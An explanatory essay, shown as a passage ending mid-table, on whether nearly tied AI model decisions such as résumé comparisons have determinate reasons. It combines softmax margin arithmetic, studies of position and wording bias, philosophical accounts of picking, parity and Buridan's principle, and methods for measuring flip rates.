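# Whether nearly tied model decisions have determinate reasons

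## What a nearly tied decision is, and what it would mean for it to have a reason

Many AI systems decide by giving each option a numerical score and returning the highest-scoring one. Language models do this when they answer a multiple-choice question or name the better of two candidates, and classifiers do it when they approve or refuse a loan. A decision is nearly tied when the top two scores are almost equal. Such a decision can change when someone rewords the question, reorders the options or runs the model again. Anyone who has to defend, audit or appeal the outcome then needs to know whether it reflects a stable weighing of considerations or is arbitrary, and how to tell.

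For an example from hiring, *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested how language models choose between two résumés of similar quality, showing each pair in both orders. The prompt told the models to act as a hiring manager, select the stronger candidate and reply with only a name. When both résumés came from the best of four quality tiers, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, named the first-listed candidate in all 192 comparisons. It chose Charles Wilson over Andrew Harris when Wilson's résumé came first, and Harris when the order was reversed. When both résumés came from the weakest tier, it named the second-listed candidate every time.

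The order of candidates also affects other models' choices, though the direction varies. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, ran a comparable test on 22 models with closely matched CVs. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 favoured that position. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four newer models, and all four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues had added or removed qualifications to make one résumé better, so these pairs were not ties on the merits. But a decision is nearly tied, in the sense used here, when the model's scores for the candidates are close, which can happen even if the candidates are far apart in merit, and may not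 happen when they are evenly matched.

### From scores to a decision

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. For two options with scores a and b, this comes to:

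p(A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) points out that, in the two-token case, the right-hand side depends only on the difference a − b. Scores of 2.10 and 2.00 therefore give the same probabilities as scores of 102.10 and 102.00. The margin is the difference between the best and second-best scores before softmax.

Suppose a small influence, such as a bonus for being listed first, adds 0.2 to the lower of the two scores. The table shows the effect on a nearly tied decision and on a clear one.

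| Scores | Margin | Probabilities | Scores after the shift | Probabilities after the shift | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 and 2.00 | 0.10 | 52.5% and 47.5% | 2.10 and 2.20 | 47.5% and 52.5% | reversed |
| 5.00 and 1.00 | 4.00 | 98.2% and 1.8% | 5.00 and 1.20 | 97.8% and 2.2% | unchanged |

Yin and colleagues use much the same arithmetic to build intuition for their results. If one option is worth 5 and the other 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2, then whichever option comes first wins.

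This can happen even if the influence is no larger in close calls. Fu and colleagues ran the same prompts 50 times, alongside other prompts, on four models and four types of chip, and recorded the small numerical differences between runs. The logits varied by about the same amount whatever the probability, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they were between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. This is because, under softmax, a tiny change in the margin moves a probability of 0.5 about fourteen times as far as it moves a probability of 0.982.

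A system can turn these probabilities into a choice by taking the top option, which engineers call greedy decoding, or by sampling, which means drawing an option at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are. The system divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax, so a higher temperature makes the draw more even. At a temperature of 0.5 the leading option in the close call rises from 52.5% to 55.0%, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 51.2%, but the ranking of the options stays the same. Temperature 0 means, by convention, taking the top option. The system then gives that option whether its score leads by 0.10 or by 4, and the answer does not show how close the other option came.

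A margin is easiest to read when the whole decision rests on one token. If the prompt labels the options A and B, an investigator can take the probabilities of the two letters as the next token and rescale them to add up to one. But the model often writes a long analysis first, and a close call anywhere in it can decide the outcome. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) records such a point in two greedy runs of the same question. In one run the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two texts diverged from there. The margin, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, was about 0.12 in the first run and about 0.0002, in favour of the other word, in the second. Rounding caused the difference. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a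 different order can give a slightly different sum, and the hardware set-up affects that order. When a decision follows a long analysis, no single pair of token scores gives its margin, so an investigator has to estimate how close it was from repeated runs.

Ordinary classifiers have fewer options and usually decide in one step. In an invented loan classifier, the score for approval minus the score for refusal equals 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1, with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 gets a zero, as does one with an income of 60 and a debt of 20. Both are on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's two best classes score the same. An applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 10 is approved with a margin of 0.10, while one with an income of 120 and the same debt is approved with a margin of 4. Two thousand more in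 debt would change the decision for the applicant earning 42 to a refusal, but not for the one earning 120. Nothing is wrong with that reversal, since debt is relevant to whether to lend.

When a decision is far from the boundary, even serious considerations may not change it. Roy and colleagues had the model MiniMax-M3 score résumés for a software engineering job out of 100. The model wrote these scores out, so they aren't logits, but the same reasoning applies. The baseline résumé averaged 72.0, compared with 59.5 after they removed three required qualifications and 81.2 after they added three preferred ones. When asked separately for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time. The cutoff that best matched its yes-or-no answers across all the jobs was 53, and all three averages were above it.

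### Changes that have no bearing on the answer

An irrelevant change is a change to the input or the run that does not affect which option is better. If the chosen option changes as a result, the decision has flipped. The three main kinds of irrelevant change are changes to the wording, the order and the random seed.

The wording of the question or of the options can influence a model's answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark of logically equivalent comparison questions, some phrased with "more" and others with "less" or "equal". The phrasing steers models towards the word in the question. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) varies the options instead, changing how a résumé presents a candidate but not the record of competence. The screening model scores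 each résumé separately, so listing order has no effect. A flip occurs when the decision between two candidates changes with the presentation. A flip shows instability but does not by itself show error, because the second decision may be the correct one.

The order of the options reversed the choice between Wilson and Harris. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal as an order-invariant decision rule, which returns the same probabilities over the options for every order in which they are listed. Reading off the probabilities of option letters fails this test because the order determines which letter each option receives. But position and label are separate influences. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) summarises research in which Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia varied the two independently on GPT-3,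 GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The models chose the first-listed option 63% of the time, and the option labelled B over the one labelled C 74% of the time. Telling the models that order did not matter made no significant difference.

When the system samples, its choice depends on the random seed, a number that fixes the series of pseudo-random draws. If any draw below 0.525 selects the leading option in the close call above, a seed that yields 0.31 selects that option and a seed that yields 0.80 selects its rival, even though the prompt and scores are the same. At temperature 0 there is no draw, but reruns can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which engineers sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for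 the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes requests in groups whose size depends on how busy it is, and the group size affects rounding in the model's calculations.

Someone has to judge which changes are irrelevant, and that depends on the question. Polished phrasing is much more relevant to hiring a copy editor than a nurse. Replacing "stronger candidate" with "safer hire" changes the question being asked. Listing order can also be informative if whoever compiled the list ranked it. A reversal counts as a flip only once someone has ruled these possibilities out.

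### Causes, reasons, and reasons for one option rather than another

Suppose Harris asks why the model chose Wilson. He might be asking what caused the output. The causes include the model's trained weights, the text of the prompt, the order of the résumés, the rounding and, if the output was sampled, the random draw. He might instead be asking what counted in favour of Wilson, and the answer could be an engineering licence and ten years of experience. Most likely he wants to know what counted in favour of choosing Wilson over him. If Harris also has a licence and ten years of experience, those facts give no reason to prefer Wilson, even though they are good reasons to hire him.

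The last two questions are easy to confuse because a list of the winner's merits seems to answer both. A merit counts only to the extent that the rival lacks it, has less of it, or has nothing else to offset it. The closer the decision, the more likely it is that the same list would have supported the rival equally well.

From here on, the working definition of a determinate reason is a consideration that bears on the question, favours the chosen option over the rejected one, and still does so after irrelevant changes. This definition concerns how the content of the input contributes to the scores, and doesn't require a model to understand or believe anything.

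A decision can have a complete cause and no determinate reason. When the Thinking Machines engineers changed the arithmetic so that group size no longer affected the rounding, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. A hiring model run this way at temperature 0 would give the same name every time it received the same prompt, and an engineer could replay the computation and account for every digit. But if the model names whichever of two equally good candidates comes first, the only thing in that account that separates Wilson from Harris is their order in the list. That order is a tie-breaker, a feature that settles a close call without bearing on which option is better. Reproducibility guarantees a cause that an auditor can trace, but that cause may be only a tie-breaker.

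Stability is also not enough for a decision to have a reason. A rule that always chose the name earlier in the alphabet would make the same choice under every reordering, paraphrase and new seed, but never for a reason related to the job. Yin and colleagues found a similar effect in Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of 128 direct comparisons that balanced both the résumés and the order. The name had a steady influence on the choice but no bearing on merit, so it fails the first half of the definition.

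Legal questions show how the second half can fail. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took disputes on which American appeals judges had split and put each one to several models 20 times, in identical words and at temperature 0. On some questions, the same model found for one party in some runs and for the other in the rest. A legal expert who read pairs of opposing answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers weighed the arguments or interests differently. One case turned on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. The models found that it did not when they upheld the restriction, and that it did when they ruled the other way. Every consideration bore on the question, and each ruling had real support. But the balance between the considerations changed from run to run, and a determinate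 reason for one party over the other would have had to lie in that balance.

A decision that flips can still have a determinate reason. The definition requires the consideration to keep favouring the same option, even if something else outweighs it. In the example with values of 5 and 5.1, the option worth 5.1 is better by 0.1 in both orders, but a bonus of 0.2 for first place means that whichever option comes first wins. When the better option comes first, a determinate reason supports the choice, even though swapping the order would have reversed it. When the worse option comes first, there is still a determinate reason, but it favours the option that wasn't chosen. If both options had been worth 5, the flips would have looked the same from outside, but there would have been no reason to choose either option over the other. Philosophers call this picking, which means selecting one option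 without preferring it to the other.

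## The rival answers to the question

Picking is one of five accounts of what happens in a close call. On the second account, even a small margin reflects a reason. On the third, the reasons support each option without favouring either. On the fourth, the wording of the question creates the preference. On the fifth, neither option is better, but they are not equally good either. Philosophers developed most of these ideas for human choosers, and much of the discussion goes back to Buridan's ass, the example of a hungry donkey between two equally good piles of hay.

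Buridan's ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves, because it has no reason to go to one rather than the other. The ass is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, although he was not the first to pose the problem. Strickland's *God's problem of multiple choice* quotes Leibniz, who accepted this conclusion because he held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, so a truly indifferent will would not act at all. But he doubted that such indifference ever occurs.

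### Even a small margin reflects a reason

A doubt like Leibniz's can be raised about models. A model computes its scores from the input, so if Wilson gets 2.10 and Harris 2.00, something must have made the difference. On this view, a close decision has determinate reasons just as a clear one does, despite its smaller margin. The example of options worth 5 and 5.1 supports the view, because one option is still better by 0.1 even when a bonus for first place hides that difference.

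But whatever made the difference need not be a reason. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, cup colour predicts the choice perfectly, but it isn't the person's reason. Listing order, unlike cup colour, can change a model's scores as well as predict them, but it has no bearing on who is the better candidate.

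Sometimes the scores are exactly equal. Many systems compute in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.05 and 20.00 both become 20. A program that takes the largest score then needs a rule for ties. A common rule is to return whichever tied entry comes first in the list, and the output looks the same as if that entry had scored higher.

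An investigator can test this account by showing the model the candidates in both orders and under many paraphrases. If one candidate keeps a small lead throughout, and the lead comes from something relevant such as a licence, the small margin reflected a reason. If the lead disappears, or switches between the candidates with each new batch of paraphrases, the account fails for that decision.

### Good reasons for each option, but none for one over the other

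The best case for this account is the legal disputes that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put to models, in which a legal expert could fault neither of two opposing answers. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* describes "Hard Cases" with this structure, in which reasons support each option but don't settle the choice when weighed against each other.

The donkey's position is similar. Strickland points out that in any real version of the problem, the donkey has already rejected starvation, and it would starve if it stood still. It has an excellent reason to eat one of the bales but no reason to choose the left one over the right. Likewise, an employer with one vacancy and two good candidates has a strong reason to hire one of them.

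Two kinds of evidence would count against this account. First, deleting Wilson's engineering licence from his résumé might not lower his score. In that case the licence was not among the model's reasons for him, even if it appears in the model's written explanation. Second, one candidate might keep the lead through reruns and paraphrases because of a relevant strength, which would be a reason for that candidate over the other. Even if tests find neither result, the account leaves open what settled the decision.

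### The model picks

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave the standard account of how people settle such cases in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when their preferences are symmetrical. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who wants a sweet and may take only one from a bowl of seemingly identical sweets. She calls such decisions "small", meaning that the reasons balance, not that the outcome is trivial.

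Pettigrew, reviewing Ullmann-Margalit's essay collection *Normal Rationality*, explains that picking can also occur between options that aren't identical, when the known differences have no bearing on value or when the person doesn't know the differences. People often cope by deciding in advance how to decide. A shopper might always take the left-hand can of soup. Someone who watched her every week would be wrong to conclude that she prefers left-hand cans, since her habit comes from being indifferent between the cans. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser used this point against the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they take.

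With the best résumés, GPT-4o-mini always named the first-listed candidate, a pattern that resembles the shopper's. The listing order explains which of the two candidates won, without reference to the résumés' contents. Ullmann-Margalit separates causes, which operate on the physical level, from reasons, which operate on the logical level. On this distinction, the listing order is a cause of the model's answer but not a reason for it. The comparison with the shopper is imperfect because she adopted her rule to save effort, while nobody adopted the model's, and because the model favored the second-listed candidate when the résumés were weakest.

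When someone deliberately adopts a tie-breaker, there can be good reasons for the rule even though there are none for the option it selects. Pettigrew's example is the presumption of innocence. Evenly balanced evidence gives no reason to think the defendant innocent rather than guilty, but a society can have strong reasons to acquit, because it would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. A fixed rule also prevents judges from breaking ties in haphazard or discriminatory ways.

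The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Choice without Preference*, set a stricter standard. According to Strickland, Rescher considers a man offered two identical dates to eat, who can take neither, use a procedure that favours one of them, or select at random. Taking neither leaves him with nothing. Both other options get him a date, but only random selection treats the two dates equally. Strickland objects that this argument assumes the options are worth having. If a psychopath asks a man to choose between a bullet in the left temple and one in the right, the man should refuse to answer.

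Rescher thought that the human mind could do the randomising in less important cases, and that a person who flips a coin has made a selection but not, strictly, a choice. The blog post *Decision-Time for the Donkey* (2013) quotes both remarks and objects to the first, because people show marked biases when they try to produce random numbers in their heads. Language models have a similar weakness, and in Rozado's test they tended to favour the first-listed candidate. If those decisions were cases of picking, they fell short of Rescher's standard of randomness, which a separate random draw at even odds would meet.

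If the picking account is right, nothing systematic will remain once an investigator has balanced out the order, labels and other tie-breakers. If the model still favours one candidate for relevant reasons, it had a preference that the tie-breakers were obscuring. There may also be something between picking and preference. *The Act of Choice* argues that people who can't judge which option is best often draw on abilities that make their choice different from random picking. A sign of this in a model would be that, when it gives candidates almost equal scores, its choices still agree with later evidence about them more often than chance.

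### The question constructs the preference

Picking presupposes that the model weighed the options and found them equal. On a more sceptical account, the model neither weighed the options nor had a preference until someone phrased the question. When a model leans towards the word used in a comparison question, such as "more" or "less", a sceptic would say that each wording produces its own preference. The sceptic would therefore reject the natural description of this lean as a bias, because it assumes that the model has a real preference for the wording to distort.

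This is somewhat plausible given how language models work. A model that compares Wilson and Harris computes their scores afresh from the whole prompt, including the wording, and has no stored ranking of the two to look up. Wang (2025) goes further in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, arguing that a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday is role-playing a decision-maker by predicting the next token, and that its internal process is hard to interpret as weighing any objective or value.

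The sceptical account and the picking account make different predictions about large margins. A tie-breaker that adds 0.2 to a score can reverse only decisions with a margin below 0.2. Wording that changes how much each consideration counts can reverse decisions with much larger margins. Suppose Wilson rates 8 for technical skill and 5 for communication, and Harris rates 5 and 8. If one phrasing leads the model to weight skill at 70% and communication at 30%, Wilson beats Harris by 7.1 to 5.9. If an equivalent phrasing reverses the weights, Harris wins by the same wide margin.

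If a preference estimated from one set of paraphrases predicted the model's choices under a new set, that would count against the sceptic, because something stable would have existed before the new wording. A general tendency to value technical skill over communication, learned in training, would be enough, even without a stored ranking of Wilson and Harris. The sceptic could also be right about some pairs of options and wrong about others.

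### Neither equal nor ranked

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity. This contradicts what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, the assumption that if two things are comparable, one must be better or they must be equally good. Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Some philosophers think that this question has an answer but we may be unable to find it, others that the two are incomparable, and others that "more creative" is too vague to settle the matter. Chang argues that some cases like this are cases of parity.

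In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) explains parity with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. Both are delicious, but one is tart and refreshing and the other sweet and comforting. The difference in tastiness between them is real, unlike the zero difference between the sorbet and itself, but it favours neither dessert. Adding a little whipped cream to the pie may not settle the choice, which is one sign that the two are not equal. Chang matches each relation with an appropriate response.

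| How A and B compare | Does the difference favour one? | Size of the difference | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes, A | More than zero | Choose A |
| Equally good | No | Zero | Pick either |
| On a par | No | More than zero | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | None, not even zero | Plump for either |

Plumping is arbitrary, like picking, but the person who plumps has not concluded that the options are equal. Someone who commits puts their will behind a feature of one option, such as the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy, and so creates a new reason to choose that option. Someone who drifts takes an option without committing to it, perhaps to please their parents. Chang also distinguishes incomparability from incommensurability, by which she means only the lack of a common unit of measurement.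 No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement is clearly worth more.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, contends that one of the main arguments for parity depends on the vagueness of "comparable with". If he is right, that argument doesn't establish a fourth relation.

A model's final scores can't represent parity, though parity may well describe two résumés with different strengths. The difference between two scores is positive, negative or zero, with no fourth possibility. Wang makes this argument about systems that optimise a single scoring function, using "incommensurable" for any options that are neither ranked nor equal. He adds that near-even probabilities don't reveal such cases, because they also result from uncertainty and equality. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that replacing each score with a range would not produce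 parity either, and offers a mathematical proof that ranges of value are incompatible with it.

Wang proposes using several scoring models that weight the objectives slightly differently. With equal weights, Wilson and Harris in the example above both score 6.5. If technical skill gets 55% of the weight, Wilson leads by 6.65 to 6.35, and if it gets 45%, Harris leads by the same amount. Identical candidates would tie under every weighting. Wang treats disagreement among the models as the sign of a hard choice, though he has not tested the idea. The candidates would not be on a par if the same one came out ahead under every reasonable weighting, or if a slight improvement to either résumé always decided the choice.

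Identifying a hard choice doesn't resolve it. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that robots can't use Chang's solution, which is to create a reason by making a commitment, and Wang also doubts that current AI agents have the autonomy to do so. Unless a person steps in, something other than a commitment has to settle the decision, possibly the same kind of tie-breaker as in picking.

### Why a network always answers

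The donkey starves because it can't decide in time. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed in *Buridan's Principle* (2012) that this danger doesn't depend on how the donkey thinks. He puts one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, starts the donkey at some point x between them, and writes A_t(x) for its position after t seconds. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. Lamport assumes continuity, which means, roughly, that a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in the later position. As x moves from 0 to 1, A_t(x) must therefore pass through every value in between. So however much time passes, there is a range of starting points from which the donkey has not yet reached either bale.

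According to Buridan's principle, no continuous mechanism can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input varies continuously. It can drop the time limit or allow intermediate outcomes. Lamport applies this to a driver who stops at a railway crossing and must either wait for the train or go. For some range of arrival times, the car is on the track when the train comes. Random disturbances don't remove the danger, because they are as likely to keep one ball on a knife edge as to knock another off. We don't see donkeys starve between two piles of hay because the range of positions that would lead to this is extremely small.

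A neural network seems to break the principle. It selects a candidate after a fixed number of operations, however close the scores are. The scores can vary smoothly with the network's inputs, so the margin between two candidates can pass through zero without a jump. The jump comes in the last step, when the system takes the highest score, so a lead of 0.0002 is enough to select either Wilson or Harris. Lamport explains why digital computers can normally make such comparisons on time. A stored bit has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer reads it only after it has settled, so the comparison doesn't start from a continuous input. The principle applies again when a computer has to digitise a video signal or respond to a device that runs on its own clock. For a typed résumé, any such step is over before the network starts.

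Under Buridan's principle, a continuous mechanism takes longer to decide as it gets closer to the point of balance, so a delay is a sign that the decision was close. The principle doesn't limit how quickly a network can decide. A network takes just as long to compare nearly equal scores as very different ones, so its timing doesn't show whether the decision was close. Strickland supposes that a robot programmed to approach haystacks, and able to measure distances very precisely, would approach neither of two equidistant ones. But a robot that took the highest score and broke exact ties by list position would approach one immediately. So the fact that a system acted is no evidence that it had a reason to prefer what it chose, though Leibniz's view would support that inference.

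A system can also report probabilities instead of making a discrete choice, as Lamport's alternative allows. Softmax converts a lead of 0.0002 into probabilities of 50.005% and 49.995%, which change smoothly as the lead passes from one candidate to the other. But if there is only one vacancy, someone still has to use these probabilities to choose a candidate.

### Why a default rule has a boundary too

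A default rule for close calls, such as an employer tossing a coin whenever the margin is below 0.10, still requires a decision about which calls are close. Lamport makes this point about the driver, who could stop whenever he can't decide whether it is safe to cross. He writes that this "merely pushes the decision back one level", because the driver must still decide whether he can decide. Lamport's notes on *Buridan's Principle* describe a similar proposal from a 2008 *New York Times* article, which suggested settling very close elections by a coin toss to avoid disputes over the exact count. People would instead dispute whether the count was close enough for a toss.

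The employer's rule has the same flaw. A margin of 0.0999 leads to a coin toss and a margin of 0.1001 doesn't, so a rounding error can determine whether the rule applies. The rule replaces the single boundary at a margin of zero with two, one where Wilson leads by 0.10 and one where Harris does. A further rule for margins close to 0.10 would need its own threshold.

The rule does reduce how much a tiny change in the scores can alter a candidate's chances at each boundary. Without the rule, such a change can take Harris from certain rejection to certain appointment, but with it, the change can take him only from certain rejection to an even chance, or from an even chance to certain appointment. If the lottery's odds shift gradually with the margin, as they do when a system samples from its probabilities, nobody's chances change suddenly, although each draw still produces a single name. To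 remove the boundary, the employer would have to ignore the scores and, for example, always appoint the first-listed candidate. Lamport's equivalent is a driver who always waits for the train, even when he reaches the crossing an hour early.

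## Measuring how close a decision is and how easily it flips

An employer who wants to toss a coin whenever the margin is below 0.10 first has to estimate the margin, or how close the decision is. An investigator who wants to know whether a model preferred a candidate or merely picked one needs that estimate too, and then has to make changes that should not matter and count how often the choice flips.

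### Estimating the margin

If the answer is a single token and the model's scores are available, one pass through the model gives the probabilities of the two answers, and the margin is the natural logarithm of their ratio. Recording only the winning answer loses this information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o rate pairs of texts separately on a scale from 1 to 9. When they took the most probable rating for each text, 17% of the pairs tied. When they averaged all nine ratings, weighted by their probabilities, the averages identified the better text in those tied pairs with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

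The final scores are much less informative about how close a decision was when the model writes an analysis first. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which of two texts was better and measured the spread of its probabilities over the possible verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one benchmark the average standard deviation was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it. After writing its reasoning, the model almost always put nearly all its probability on one verdict, even if another run might have reached the opposite one.

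In such cases, or when a provider does not disclose scores, the investigator can run the same prompt many times with sampling switched on and count the choices. If the model chooses Wilson in 60 of 100 runs at temperature 1, the estimated probability is 60% and the equivalent margin is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. A few runs give only a rough estimate. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models, ten times each. Ten identical answers suggest a clear decision but don't establish one, because a model that chooses an option 74% of the time would still choose it in all ten runs about once in every 20 sets of ten.

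The investigator can also ask about each option alone. Huang and colleagues put a yes-or-no question about each option o and compute

f(o) = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

If the model says yes to Wilson with a probability of 80% and to Harris with 78%, their scores are 1.39 and 1.27, a margin of 0.12. Listing order can't affect this margin, but the model never compares the candidates. Huang and colleagues found that choosing by these scores alone was less accurate than scoring the options and then comparing the leading ones side by side. Separate scoring is therefore better for checking how close a decision is than for making it.

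### Why a confident answer can still flip

A margin measured with the candidates in only one order reflects both their merits and their positions. Suppose Wilson's résumé is better by 0.1 and being listed first adds 3. With Wilson first, he leads by 3.1 and gets a probability of 95.7%. With Harris first, Harris leads by 2.9 and gets 94.8%. Someone who tried only one order would conclude that the decision was clear.

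Huang and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with lists of 20 options. Its average confidence when given the options in a single order stayed between 93% and 99.5%, even for groups of questions where shuffling them changed more than a third of the answers. The separate yes-or-no scores did distinguish those questions from the stable ones.

Confidence predicts flips better in some other models. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) tested Laya, a model built to answer multiple-choice questions in one step. Changing the order flipped its answers on 54% of the questions where it was least confident, but only 8% of those where it was most confident. Each model has to be tested this way to find out whether its confident answers are stable.

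### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Researchers usually generate paraphrases with a language model and then check them. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* for prompts that ask a model to grade texts. Claude 3 Opus wrote four variants of each prompt, and human reviewers checked that the meaning was intact. Three annotators then rated whether each pair of prompts set the same task, giving an average rating of 76 out of 100. Embedding similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts, averaged 0.93, where 1 means identical. It did not predict whether two prompts would produce the same grades (correlation −0.11, not statistically significant).

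The annotators' figure of 76 suggests that some variants may have changed the task. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and its variant asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". For a dense but intelligible response, the correct answer is yes to the first wording and no to the second, so a model that gave those answers would be following its instructions.

A dataset from Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, has a similar problem. One question asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and its paraphrase asks at which "geographical location". Llama 3.1 answered the paraphrase with "Sudan's confluence", which counted as a failure because the expected answer was Khartoum, even though a confluence is a geographical location. The researchers had told the models that wrote the variants to preserve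 the meaning, and had filtered the results for similarity.

Asking whether a careful reader could properly answer the two versions differently is a better test than measuring their similarity. The investigator can also give both versions to people and see whether their answers change. Subasic and colleagues had ten annotators grade texts under the reworded instructions, and the annotators agreed with one another far more than the models' grades agreed across wordings. Changes of meaning are therefore less likely to explain most of the models' inconsistency, though any individual variant may still have changed the meaning.

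It also helps to paraphrase only the parts of a case that bear on the decision. Chandak and colleagues separated these phrases, such as a patient's wishes, from the neutral background in each clinical case. They reworded only those phrases, at five levels, from about 20% to 100% of the words. If flips become much more common with heavier rewording, the investigator should check whether the heavily reworded versions changed the meaning before attributing the flips to the model.

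### Reordering the options

Two options can appear in only two orders, and the investigator should run both. Five options have 120 possible orders, and twelve have about 479 million. A common shortcut is cyclic rotation, which moves the first option to the end and repeats until each option has taken each position once. For three options, this gives ABC, BCA and CAB.

However, rotation keeps most options next to the same neighbours. In those three lists, B comes straight after A twice and never straight before it, and the orders ACB, CBA and BAC never occur. An option's neighbours can affect the model's answer. When Huang and colleagues rearranged only the options that the model had nearly ruled out, about as many answers changed as when they rearranged the three leading options.

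A random sample of orders avoids this restriction. Khan and L used every rotation for questions with up to five options and six random orders for those with twelve. They used the same six orders for every question and model, so that no model got a more favorable sample than another.

After reordering the options, the investigator has to translate the model's answer back into the option it stands for. If the model answers "A" both before and after Wilson and Harris swap places, its choice has flipped even though the letter hasn't changed.

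### What to compare the flips with

Some flips would have happened without any change to the input. To estimate how many, the investigator reruns the original input as many times as the changed one, with the same settings. The resulting flip rate is the retest baseline. It can be above zero even at temperatures near zero. When Subasic and colleagues ran identical prompts five times at a temperature of 0.00001, the judgements matched 89.8% of the time. Agreement was far lower at 0.7, so a baseline measured at one temperature can't be used at another.

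A model may have a low flip rate only because its answers don't depend on what the text says. GPT-4o-mini named the first-listed candidate in every comparison of the best résumés, so it would pass any paraphrase test that kept the order fixed. A paraphrase test therefore also needs a meaning-reversing control, which is a change that should affect the answer. For example, the investigator could move the engineering licence from Wilson's résumé to Harris's and check whether Harris does better.

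Chandak and colleagues used both comparisons on three models. Their control reversed the phrases that bore on the choice, so that a patient who had wanted treatment A now wanted treatment B. The mean flip rate was 3% on retest, below 9% at every level of paraphrase, and 23% after the reversal. The last rate need not be near 100%, because other facts in the case may still favour the original recommendation by a wide margin. The increase to 23% shows that the models were using the phrases, which makes their stability under paraphrase more meaningful.

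Another way to test a decision is to reverse the question. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) compares models' accuracy when the prompt asks for the smaller of two entities rather than the larger. A model that named the same entity both times would be perfectly stable but would get one of the two questions wrong.

### Flip rate and agreement

With one run of each version, the two basic measures are:

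flip rate = (number of decisions whose choice changed) / (number of decisions tested)

excess = flip rate under the change − retest baseline

An investigator who runs each version several times needs a reference choice to compare the runs against. Chandak and colleagues use the majority choice in ten retest runs and count the share of runs that differ from it. They calculate the retest baseline from the same ten runs, which makes it too low for close calls. If a decision is a coin toss, ten runs will differ from their own majority 34% of the time on average, leaving out ties, while ten new runs will differ from it 50% of the time. A paraphrase with no effect would then seem to add 16 percentage points. Because the error exaggerates the effect of paraphrasing, it doesn't undermine their finding that the effect was small. An investigator can avoid the error by using one batch of runs to set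 the majority and another to measure the baseline.

Published flip rates also differ in what they count. The table shows the flip rate under three definitions for a decision that goes to Wilson in 90% of independent runs.

| What counts as a flip | Used by | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| A run departs from the majority choice | Chandak and colleagues | 10% |
| One run of the changed version differs from one run of the original | Huang and colleagues | 18% |
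| At least one of six orders gives a different choice from the rest | Khan and L | 47% |

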